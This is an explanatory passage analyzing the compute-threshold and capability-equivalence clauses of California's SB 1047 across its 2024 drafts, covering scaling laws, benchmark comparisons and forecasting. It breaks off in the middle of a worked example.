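# Capability-equivalence clauses in California's frontier AI bills

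## What SB 1047 regulated and why it counted computing power

Senate Bill 1047 was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to help cause mass casualties or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, and to take precautions until they could rule that ability out. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill and the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener's later bill on the subject, SB 53, became law in 2025.

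SB 1047 applied to "covered models", which its drafts from February to June 2024 defined in two ways. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A model trained with fewer operations was also covered if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform about as well as a model trained on that scale in 2024. The drafts included this second test, the capability-equivalence clause, because operations are easy to count but the count becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do over time.

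### The bills from 2024 to 2026

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill history in LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists four revised texts, dated 20 March and 8, 16 and 30 April, and two policy committee votes with no votes against. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May. In June, Assembly amendments replaced the capability-equivalence clause with a minimum training cost. A California Assembly committee analysis from that month says the bill targets models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, according to FastDemocracy's page of the same name (2024).

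Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and the law firm Foley (2024) singled out his concerns about which models it covered. Exactly one year later he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). On 18 September 2026 he also ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

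### What the developer of a covered model had to do

The early drafts centered on "hazardous capability". Under the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) as introduced, a model had this capability if people could use it to cause certain harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause otherwise. These harms were the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon resulting in mass casualties; at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same amount of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human; and other threats of comparable severity. The capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out.

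Before training a model, the developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and was exempt from most of the other duties. The bill called this a "positive safety determination" in its February text and a "limited duty exemption" from 16 April.

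A developer that could not make this finding had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. It had to be able to shut the model down promptly on all machines in its custody or control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that named specific tests and the results that would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability. The protocol had to be detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not begin training.

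Developers had to test a model after training it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the 2 April hearing, describes the requirements that followed. If the tests did not clear the model, the developer had to put safeguards in place before releasing it, have a senior officer certify compliance every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and up to 30 percent for later violations. Most of these duties did not apply to makers of derivative models, meaning copies or modifications of an existing model or combinations of it with other software. The original developer also had to guard against harm done with derivative models.

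Opinions differed on how heavy this burden was. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a favorable review on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated that testing would probably cost less than 1 percent as much as training a next-generation model, on the grounds that every large developer except Meta already ran similar tests. The review was less favorable toward the ban on starting a risky training run, because a developer can test a model for harm only after training it.

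### Counting operations

That objection points to a practical problem for the whole bill. Several duties applied before there was a model to examine, so a developer had to know in advance whether the law would apply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives this as the reason governments count computing power: regulating by capability would be more direct, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even after release.

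Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that it is the best available first filter for regulators. A developer can estimate it before training from the model's design and the amount of data, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing how the model works. A developer that uses less compute to stay under a threshold will get a weaker model if its methods stay the same. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts small companies and universities.

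The quantity is a total number of operations, not a speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Ten thousand of these chips running at full speed would need about a year to reach 10^26. SB 1047 did use a measure of speed in its rules for operators of large computing clusters, who had to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. Those rules applied to clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 in just under twelve days.

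For language models there is a simple estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of about six.

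Meta's largest model of July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, shows the arithmetic. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the same figure. It is a little over a third of 10^26, so the model would not have met SB 1047's numerical test. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to meet it. The formula is still standard. *UberWeb* (2026) applies it but counts only the active parameters of "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

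Heim and Koessler note that there is no standardized method for measuring computing power, and that regulators disagree on whether to include the operations used to refine a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler would leave those operations out because they usually come to about 1 percent of the total, but a recital to the European Union's AI Act includes them.

### Why compute predicts average performance

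A count of operations is useful to a legislator only if it is related to what models can do. Kaplan and colleagues supplied the main evidence that it is. They trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and measured each one's "loss", a number that is lower the better the model predicts the next token. The loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. When developers divide compute well between model size and data, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Because the curve is regular, a developer can train small models and extend the curve to estimate roughly what loss a large one will reach. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, says the practical value of such "scaling laws" is that developers can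 estimate the improvement before they commit to an expensive training run.

Loss alone is a poor guide to whether a model can write software or answer a chemistry question, so developers also use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a score. MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, MATH of competition mathematics, GPQA of difficult science questions and HumanEval of short programming tasks. Meta's three Llama 3.1 models show how scores change with compute, because they differ greatly in compute but come from the same developer and similar data. The compute figures for the two smaller models come from applying the formula above to about 15 trillion tokens.

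| Model | Training compute (operations) | MMLU | MATH | GPQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 7 × 10^23 | 69.4 | 51.9 | 32.8 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 6 × 10^24 | 83.6 | 68.0 | 46.7 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 87.3 | 73.8 | 51.1 | 89.0 |

Every score rises with compute, but unevenly. On MMLU, the first increase in compute adds 14 points and the second adds fewer than 4, while on HumanEval each increase adds about 8. Meta also used its largest model to improve the smaller ones after their main training, which probably narrows the gaps.

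The link from compute to danger is weaker still. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly even while loss falls smoothly. Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should determine which models get a closer look, and that tests of those models should determine what happens next. SB 1047 largely followed that order, although its security and shutdown duties applied before any test.

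### Where 10^26 came from

California borrowed the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023). The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing powerful general-purpose models to report their training plans, their security measures and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The Secretary was to define which models the requirement covered and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary issued a definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

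The 10^26 threshold has outlived Order 14110, which President Donald Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* traces the same number from the order through SB 1047 into SB 53. Federal policy has since moved toward measuring capability. A June 2026 order calls for classified benchmarks of models' cyber abilities to determine which models qualify for a voluntary government review.

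The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff reproduced Wiener's own reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. He said that the largest models at the time had used about 10^25, and that safety tests suggested these models lacked hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs that much larger models might have them. Since average performance rises predictably with compute, he considered it "prudent and reasonable" to begin testing above 10^26.

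Wiener argued only that nobody could rule out danger beyond the range that developers had already explored, not that a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 operations. The same reasoning could support a different threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" from 10^25 operations, ten times lower. The computing power used to train Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two thresholds.

### Why a fixed number drifts

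Both figures share a weakness, which is that a given amount of compute yields better models as researchers find better training methods and cleaner data. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write this relation between compute and performance, called algorithmic efficiency, as *p* = *f*(*b*), where *b* is the compute budget, *p* is the performance it achieves and *f* is the state of the art in turning compute into performance. As *f* improves, developers can train a stronger model with the same budget or reach the same performance with a smaller one. Estimates of how fast the required compute shrinks range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026).

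Falling chip prices let more developers afford to exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations, but they do not change how good a model trained with that much computation will be.

As training becomes more efficient, models just under a fixed threshold become more capable every year. A developer could eventually match the models that worried Wiener in 2024 while staying well below 10^26. Heim and Koessler see this as a reason to lower compute thresholds over time. They also see reasons to raise them, since experience may show that models above the line are harmless, and cheaper computing may bring in small companies for which the duties are a heavy burden. If the threshold is written into a statute, either change requires an amendment.

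Early on, the Judiciary Committee's staff noted concerns that, with training becoming more efficient, the 10^26 metric would be "insufficient before long", and they presented the capability-equivalence clause as the bill's response. Under the clause, a model that matched the performance of a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations would still be covered, even if its training took far fewer.

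## How the clause was worded from February to May 2024

The capability-equivalence clause was in section 22602(f) of SB 1047. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists six versions of the bill from February to May 2024, dated 7 February, 20 March, 8, 16 and 30 April, and 16 May. Only the revisions of 20 March and 8 April changed the definition, so there were three wordings.

| Version | Numerical test | Performance test | General-capability test |
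|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024" | "Similar performance" on common benchmarks, as determined by industry practice and standards bodies | Below a benchmark threshold but "of otherwise similar general capability" |
| 20 March | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024" | Compute "sufficiently large" to expect "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 | None |
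| 8 April to 16 May | More than 10^26 operations | Same as 20 March | None |

In every version, a model needed to meet only one of the tests. The numerical test described a model that "was trained" with a certain amount of compute, although a developer had to apply the test before training began.

### The February text

The February definition set out three tests in two numbered paragraphs. The first paragraph contained the numerical test and, joined to it by "or", a performance test. The performance test covered a model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on the benchmarks commonly used for state-of-the-art foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

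The performance test ended with the words "as determined by industry best practices and relevant standard setting organizations". This could have let industry and standards bodies choose the benchmarks, or given them the larger power to decide whether a particular model performed similarly. The published text named no organization and had no rule for cases where industry practice and a standards body disagreed.

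The second paragraph contained the general-capability test, which applied to a model whose capability was "below the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but otherwise similar. The bill set no threshold on any benchmark, so the threshold was presumably the score expected of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a model matched that level on MMLU, GPQA and HumanEval but did badly on MATH, its developer could argue that its benchmark performance was not similar, but the general-capability test would still have covered it. The test also gave developers less reason to keep one score low on purpose.

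In *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark*, POLITICO reporter Eric He (2024) took "threshold" to mean 10^26 operations and described this group as models below that number with a similar general capability. The words "on a specific benchmark" are evidence against his reading, but the practical difference is small because, on either reading, the bill covered a model trained with little compute if it was capable enough overall.

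Neither the performance test nor the general-capability test stated what a model had to be similar to. The most natural reading is similarity to the model described at the start of the same definition, one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, which would have been a fixed standard. Some early readers instead compared new models with the best ones of the day. The law firm DLA Piper's alert *California's SB-1047* (2024) described the test as "similar performance to that of a state-of-the-art foundation model". In *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it covered any model as good as the current state of the art. In the bill, however, "state-of-the-art" described the models that people used the benchmarks to evaluate, not the score that a model had to reach.

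The choice of standard affected which existing models the bill would have covered. Mowshowitz counted at most three: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and, less certainly, Anthropic's Claude. *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives the training compute as about 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and probably 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra, so neither met the numerical test. Under a fixed standard, the bill would have covered them only if "similar" included somewhat weaker models.

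The clause might have mattered for Gemini Ultra, because under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, doubling compute from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations lowers a model's loss by only about 3 percent.

In later years the two standards would have had the opposite effect. A standard that rises with the best models would cover only each year's leading developers, while one fixed at the 2024 level would also cover every developer that later reached that level.

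Dean Ball, a critic whom Mowshowitz quoted, pointed out that the bill applied to any model with the required performance, whatever its compute budget, and so to startups as well as large corporations. This objection holds under either standard. Mowshowitz replied that no model with openly available weights came close to OpenAI's performance, though some might in the future. His reply was about which models met the test in early 2024, but Ball was right about the wording, since the February performance test did not require any particular amount of compute.

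### What "in 2024" could modify

The February numerical test covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". This could have meant that only models trained during 2024 counted, or that only operations carried out in that year counted. Or "in 2024" could have set the reference level for "similar performance" in the second half of the sentence, without restricting the numerical test. The table below applies each reading to three imaginary training runs, using the numerical test alone.

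| Training run | "In 2024" dates the training | "In 2024" limits the operations counted | "In 2024" sets only the reference level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^26 operations, all in 2024 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 1.5 × 10^26 operations, half in 2024 and half in 2025 | Unclear | Not covered | Covered |
| 1.5 × 10^26 operations, all in 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Under either restrictive reading, the numerical test would have been nearly useless, because no training run begun after SB 1047 took effect would have met it. The bill was not an urgency measure, so if passed in 2024 it would have taken effect at the start of 2025, too late to begin a training run in 2024.

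The performance test would have covered some of the models that the numerical test missed, but perhaps not the strongest. It required "similar" performance and did not mention better performance. A model trained with 10^27 operations in 2026 should be far better than one trained with 10^26 in 2024. Read literally, the bill would have covered models about as good as the 2024 standard and left out those well above it. A court would probably have avoided that result because the bill, as Eric He noted, was to be construed liberally to give effect to its purposes. Still, the developer of a very strong model could have argued from the text that the bill did not cover it, and Wiener's next draft removed the basis for that argument.

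### The March rewrite

On 20 March, Wiener kept the numerical test and replaced everything else with a single performance test in its own paragraph. The new test covered a model trained with compute "sufficiently large" that the model could reasonably be expected to have "similar or greater performance" compared with one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis reproduces the passage in full.

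The new wording solved two of the problems in the February text. The words "or greater" extended the clause to models better than the 2024 standard. The new text also made the comparison explicit and fixed its date, so the best models of a later year could no longer serve as the standard.

Even so, the date was easy to miss. AEI quoted the new test but replaced the comparison with a 2024 model with an ellipsis, so its readers could not tell what performance a model had to match. The Judiciary Committee's short summary of the definition also left the year out of the comparison. But AEI was right that the test went further than President Biden's executive order, which based its interim thresholds only on compute.

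The March text dropped the separate test of general capability but required the benchmarks to be ones commonly used to measure the "general performance" of state-of-the-art foundation models. This was a weaker safeguard, because the February text covered a model that did badly on those benchmarks but was just as capable in other respects, and the March text arguably did not. By 8 April the words "general capability" appeared elsewhere in the bill, in the rules for exempting a covered model.

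The reference to industry practice and standards bodies also disappeared. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee then found the definition unclear and asked who would determine which benchmarks were commonly used. The February text had named a source for the answer, though a vague one. Wiener promised the committee that he would work to clarify which models the bill covered. He amended the bill four more times before June without specifying who would choose the benchmarks.

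### Whether "sufficiently large" set a minimum

A requirement of "sufficiently large" compute sounds like a minimum separate from the performance test. The March text attached no number to it, however, and the only measure of what was sufficient was the performance that the compute could be expected to produce. The notation of Pilz and colleagues makes this easier to see. If *f* is the state of the art in turning a compute budget *b* into performance, the test covered a model when, roughly,

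*f*(*b*) today ≥ *f*(10^26) in 2024

With the methods of 2024, the smallest compute budget that satisfies this condition is 10^26 operations, the same as in the numerical test. If better methods later achieve the same performance with a tenth of the compute, the smallest budget falls to 10^25. It can also differ between developers in the same year, because a developer with better methods needs less compute. The performance test therefore always implied some minimum budget, but this minimum was not an additional condition.

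A developer could still have argued that the bill covered a model only if the amount of compute was itself the reason to expect strong performance. Courts try to give effect to every word of a statute, and Wiener could have kept the simpler February phrase, which did not mention the amount of compute.

The argument would have mattered most for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Such a model can perform much better than its own training compute would suggest. Its developer could have said that this performance came from the stronger model's answers rather than from a large amount of compute.

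The grammar of the clause makes this argument hard to sustain. The phrase "could reasonably be expected" applied to the model, and a reasonable expectation of how a model will perform takes account of everything its developer knows about how it will be trained. If 10^24 operations and a stronger model's answers are enough to reach the 2024 level, then 10^24 operations are sufficiently large. The committee's staff introduced the clause as an alternative "threshold", which fits the view that Wiener was restating the compute threshold in a form that could change over time.

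The clause had one limit, which was that it depended on expectations rather than results. It would not have covered a model that exceeded the 2024 level when nobody could reasonably have expected it to, but it would have covered one that fell short after being reasonably expected to reach that level. A developer could not have avoided the clause with an unreasonably low forecast, because the standard was what one could reasonably expect, whatever the developer believed.

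A changing minimum was especially difficult for operators of large computing clusters, who had to know which customers were buying enough computing power to train a covered model. They could compare a customer's usage with the figure in the numerical test, but the computing power needed to meet the performance test depended on the customer's training methods and data, which an operator usually cannot see.

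### The correction of 8 April

The March text still had "in 2024" in both of its tests. California Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote in a footnote to their analysis for the 2 April hearing that the words were in the numerical test by mistake. Wiener had meant to remove them in earlier amendments and had now agreed to do so. The committee approved the bill with amendments by nine votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. The State of California's 8 April text deletes the words from the numerical test but keeps them in the performance test.

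The staff did not explain the mistake, but the drafts suggest how it arose. In February, a single "in 2024" may have been meant to cover both halves of one sentence. When Wiener split that sentence in March, he gave the performance test its own reference to 2024 and apparently forgot to remove the original.

The leftover words would have caused fewer problems by March than in February. Even if the numerical test had applied only to models trained in 2024, a later model trained with more than 10^26 operations would nearly always have performed at least as well as the 2024 standard, so the performance test would have covered it. The likely exceptions were failed training runs and specialized models, such as a very large model of protein sequences, which might score poorly on benchmarks of general performance. After the correction, any model trained with more than 10^26 operations was covered,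 regardless of when it was trained or how well it performed.

The year 2024 now served only to set the reference level. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the resulting rule does not cover a model if its training takes fewer than 10^26 operations and nobody expects it to match 2024 models trained with more than that.

This wording lasted eight weeks. The amendments of 16 April left both tests unchanged, and the 5 June version shows them as deleted text beside their replacement (both versions are under LegiScan). The version the Senate passed on 21 May therefore still contained the capability-equivalence clause.

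### The purpose of the clause

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff wrote that the goal was to keep "models powerful enough to cause critical harms" covered as the metrics for setting thresholds advanced. They had in mind the growing efficiency of training.

This purpose helps explain why the clause referred to a fixed year. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, an equally capable model trained three years later for less money can help just as much. If the standard had risen with the best models, the later model would have fallen outside the bill merely because better ones existed.

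The wording served this purpose only indirectly, because the clause measured general performance and the purpose concerned harm. Wiener justified the 10^26 threshold by saying that nobody could yet rule out danger above it. That reason would have become much weaker once developers had tested several such models and found them harmless, but the clause made no allowance for such findings. A model at the 2024 level would still have been covered, and its developer would have had to rely on the exemption, which allowed comparisons with models already judged safe.

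## How a developer would have judged whether a model was equivalent

SB 1047 set out no procedure for applying the performance test. Its wording would still have required a developer, before training began, to work out how well a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 would perform, choose benchmarks for the comparison, forecast the planned model's scores on them, and decide whether those scores would be "similar or greater".

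### Whether a reference model existed

While the clause was in the bill, nobody had released a model that could serve as the standard. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a campaign page from the bill's supporters, described covered models as substantially more powerful than any that existed at the time.

At the end of 2024, probably still no released model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power used to train AI models, estimates 3.8 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3.6 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its highest estimate for any model released before 2025 is 5 × 10^25, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It has no estimate for a few 2024 models, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's video generator Veo 2, so one of those may have exceeded 10^26. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*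 (2025), the first model with an estimate above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

However, the clause depended on when a model was trained, not when it was released, and at least one training run of that size probably took place in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI switched on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the start of September 2024. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of full speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, the cluster would have reached 10^26 operations in 29 days. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, later announced that Grok-3's main training run was complete and had used ten times the compute of Grok-2 (Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*). The run ended around the turn of the year, so Grok-3 very probably passed 10^26 operations in 2024, even if xAI finished training it in January.

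OpenAI's GPT-4.5, also released in February 2025, is a harder case. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. At 40 percent of full speed, those chips would have performed between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 operations. But Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25 operations, a low-precision figure apparently based on the model's benchmark scores. The hardware estimate is more direct evidence. Even the smallest cluster in that estimate, running for the shortest time, would have passed 10^26 operations at anything above 32 percent of full speed.

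A developer applying the test in 2025 would therefore have had two likely reference models, but only outsiders' estimates of how much compute each had used.

### Which 2024 model set the standard

The clause compared the planned model with "an artificial intelligence model" trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024, but did not specify how good that model had to be. Zvi Mowshowitz understood Brian Chau, an opponent of the bill, to be claiming that even the weakest such model could set the standard. On that reading, a developer that wasted 10^26 operations on a model no better than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, would have lowered the standard to that level for everyone.

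Mowshowitz called this reading confused at best. He took the clause to describe what a state-of-the-art training run of 10^26 operations could be expected to produce in 2024. He pointed out that the clause would still have had an effect if nobody had released a model above the threshold that year, which makes sense only if the standard was hypothetical. His later post *SB 1047 Is Weakened* also describes the standard as what 10^26 operations "would have gotten you in 2024".

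Mowshowitz had the better argument. A failed training run is no evidence of how dangerous other models are, so using it as the standard would have defeated the purpose of the clause. The wording gave Chau's reading some support, though, because a model that matches the weakest example has matched "an" example. Mowshowitz conceded that the text was technically ambiguous. He proposed stating that the standard was what one could reasonably have expected to achieve with that much compute in 2024, not the level of the weakest model trained with it. He added that legislators could also refer to the strongest model available in 2024 if they wished.

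Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who broadly supported the bill, suggested a slightly different correction in *Thoughts on SB 1047*. He wanted the clause to refer to the best performance achieved with 10^26 operations and 2024 methods. This would have set a higher threshold than Mowshowitz's version, since the best result may depend on techniques that only one company has. Other developers would also have found Greenblatt's version harder to apply, because they could not know those techniques.

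Mowshowitz also asked for an exact date in 2024, and events later that year made the omission more serious than it had looked in the spring. Around September 2024, researchers developed new techniques for training "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these techniques made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the compute in the main training run. The estimate is rough and varies by benchmark. If it is even roughly right, a model trained with 10^26 operations and the methods of December 2024 could match one that would have needed about 10^27 in January, so a December standard would have covered far fewer models than a January one.

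### Choosing the benchmarks

In 2024, the developer of a language model could have drawn up a reasonable list of common benchmarks. When Epoch AI searched for large models, it looked at MMLU, MATH and GPQA, along with two public rankings, Chatbot Arena and HELM. It found no standard benchmarks for the leading image and video generators and compared them partly by users' preferences, so the developer of a video model would have had little basis for judging equivalence.

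Nobody had the authority to confirm which benchmarks were commonly used, so staff of California's Senate Judiciary Committee asked who would decide. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee there was "little to no certainty as to what this translates to in practice".

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defended the bill's vagueness. He argued that if the bill named its benchmarks, developers could easily manipulate their scores on them. He added that AI companies already compared their models with competitors' on a range of tests, so the bill asked for nothing new. In his view, developers could use common sense, consult state officials in unclear cases and leave the rest to a judge, as with any other law.

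Alexander's reply depends partly on what officials could have settled. According to the committee's summary of the March draft, the new Frontier Model Division would issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks from dangerous models. The summary does not mention guidance on which models the bill covered. Alexander was writing about a later draft and expected officials to advise on the benchmarks too, but that advice would have helped developers only once it was issued.

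Dean Ball had already objected to leaving such questions to the courts. In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, written about the February draft, he argued that a new law with little related case law should be read as written. He asked whether "general capability" in that draft meant that a model was general-purpose or that it was generally able to do some particular thing. Courts narrow unclear laws, he wrote, but only through slow and expensive litigation that can bankrupt young companies. He added that if officials enforce a law selectively, the outcome depends on whose discretion prevails.

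Alexander is right that many laws depend on terms such as "reasonable" that courts define case by case. But Ball's point about cost is especially strong here, because the unclear term determined whether a developer had any duties at all. The developer needed to know that before it spent money on training, and a court would usually have ruled years later.

Developers also had to combine the results of different benchmarks. Chau described the clause as covering a model that did well enough on any one of several unspecified benchmarks. Mowshowitz agreed that such a rule would be too broad, since a model can excel at one thing without being dangerous in general. He read "general performance" as requiring an overall judgment, which fits the wording better. Under that reading, developers still had to decide how much weight to give mathematics, programming or factual knowledge.

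Time would have made the comparison less reliable even with an agreed list:

- Benchmarks become saturated, meaning that most strong models score close to the maximum. A 2024 model and a much better successor may then differ by only a point or two. Newer and harder tests would separate them, but they have no 2024 scores unless someone can still run the old model.
- Contamination occurs when test questions end up in training data, so that a model can recall answers instead of working them out. The longer a test has been public, the more likely this is. A newer model's scores may therefore be inflated relative to those of the 2024 model.
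- Selective reporting affects the 2024 scores themselves. Companies choose which results to publish and how to run the tests, for example how many attempts a model gets at each question. A developer that copied a competitor's published scores could be comparing results obtained under different conditions.

Saturation and contamination would have tended to make weaker models look equivalent. The effect of selective reporting is less clear. A competitor's flattering scores would have raised the standard for equivalence and let other developers argue that their own models fell short. Greenblatt suspected that most benchmarks could be gamed without much increase in general capability. Partly for that reason, he preferred to drop the clause and keep only the numerical test.

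### Forecasting scores before training

Wiener told the committee that average performance was predictably related to training compute, but that performance on any individual task was less predictable. A developer would therefore have been better able to forecast general performance than a particular score.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* shows how a developer can forecast a model's benchmark score, using Llama 3.1 405B as an example. Meta first trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations to estimate how the probability that a model assigns to correct answers rises with compute. It then estimated how that probability translates into a benchmark score, adding data from its older Llama 2 models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Meta extended the curves by almost four orders of magnitude, and the forecast was only slightly too low. The result is impressive,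 but it covers only one benchmark, and Meta knew its own data and methods in detail.

The clause required a harder comparison, with a model that another company might have trained. Epoch AI has measured how much the relation between training compute and benchmark scores varies between developers, although it estimated compute from scores rather than scores from compute. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve to models whose training compute was known. It then used the curves to estimate a model's compute from its scores and took the median across benchmarks. To check the method, it left out models with known compute one at a time and tried to recover the true figures.

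| Model left out | True compute (operations) | Compute inferred from scores | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 |

The average error across all the checks, including one that left out the whole Llama 3 family, was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. DeepSeek-V2 scored about as well as a typical model trained with 4.6 times as much compute.

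These errors are for finished models with known scores. A developer planning a run would also have been unsure whether the training would go well but, unlike outsiders, could have run its own small experiments, as Meta did. A factor of two is therefore a reasonable guess at a typical developer's uncertainty, but nobody has tested it for forecasts of this kind.

Doubling compute raises scores only slightly. If scores rise smoothly between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, a 2.2-fold increase in compute adds about 1.6 points on MMLU and 3.7 on HumanEval.

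Reasoning training also made forecasting difficult. Developers add it after the main training run, at a stage that traditionally used only about a hundredth as much compute, according to Epoch AI. A developer might not have decided whether to include it by the time the forecast was due, even though that decision could matter more than any detail of the main run.

The clause also set no minimum probability for a model reaching the 2024 level. A model "could reasonably be expected" to reach that level if this was the most probable outcome. It is less clear whether a one-in-three chance was enough, but the word "could" gave a cautious regulator some basis for arguing that it was.

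### Deciding what counts as similar

The bill set no margin for "similar". Because the clause covered "similar or greater" performance, the word mattered only for models expected to fall somewhat short of the 2024 level. A developer would have had to decide how far short a model could fall and still count as similar.

Whether two models seem equivalent depends partly on how the developer expresses the difference between their scores. Llama 3.1 70B scores less than 4 points below the 405B model on MMLU, which looks close. But the smaller model gets 16.4 percent of the questions wrong and the larger one 12.7 percent, so the smaller model makes 29 percent more errors. On HumanEval it makes 77 percent more. Developers could honestly disagree about whether these models are similar.

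Some differences in benchmark scores are too small to distinguish from chance. HumanEval contains only 164 problems, so the score of a model that solves about 85 percent of them has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. A developer could have defined "similar" as within the range of chance. That would have been defensible for a single short test, but the range narrows as the number of questions grows, so the meaning of "similar" would have depended on the choice of benchmarks.

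### A model of 2 × 10^25 operations

Suppose that in July 2025 a developer planned a model with 220 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training would take about 2 × 10^25 operations. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of full speed could complete it in about two months. The training compute would be one-fifth of the numerical threshold, so only the performance test could cover the model.

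To compare the planned model with a 2024 model, the developer would have had to estimate how much training methods had improved. The table shows how much compute it would have taken on three dates in 2024 to match the planned run's performance, with an error factor of 2.2 in each direction. These estimates rest on the assumptions that the compute needed for a given performance fell threefold a year, the low end of published estimates, and that neither model had reasoning training.

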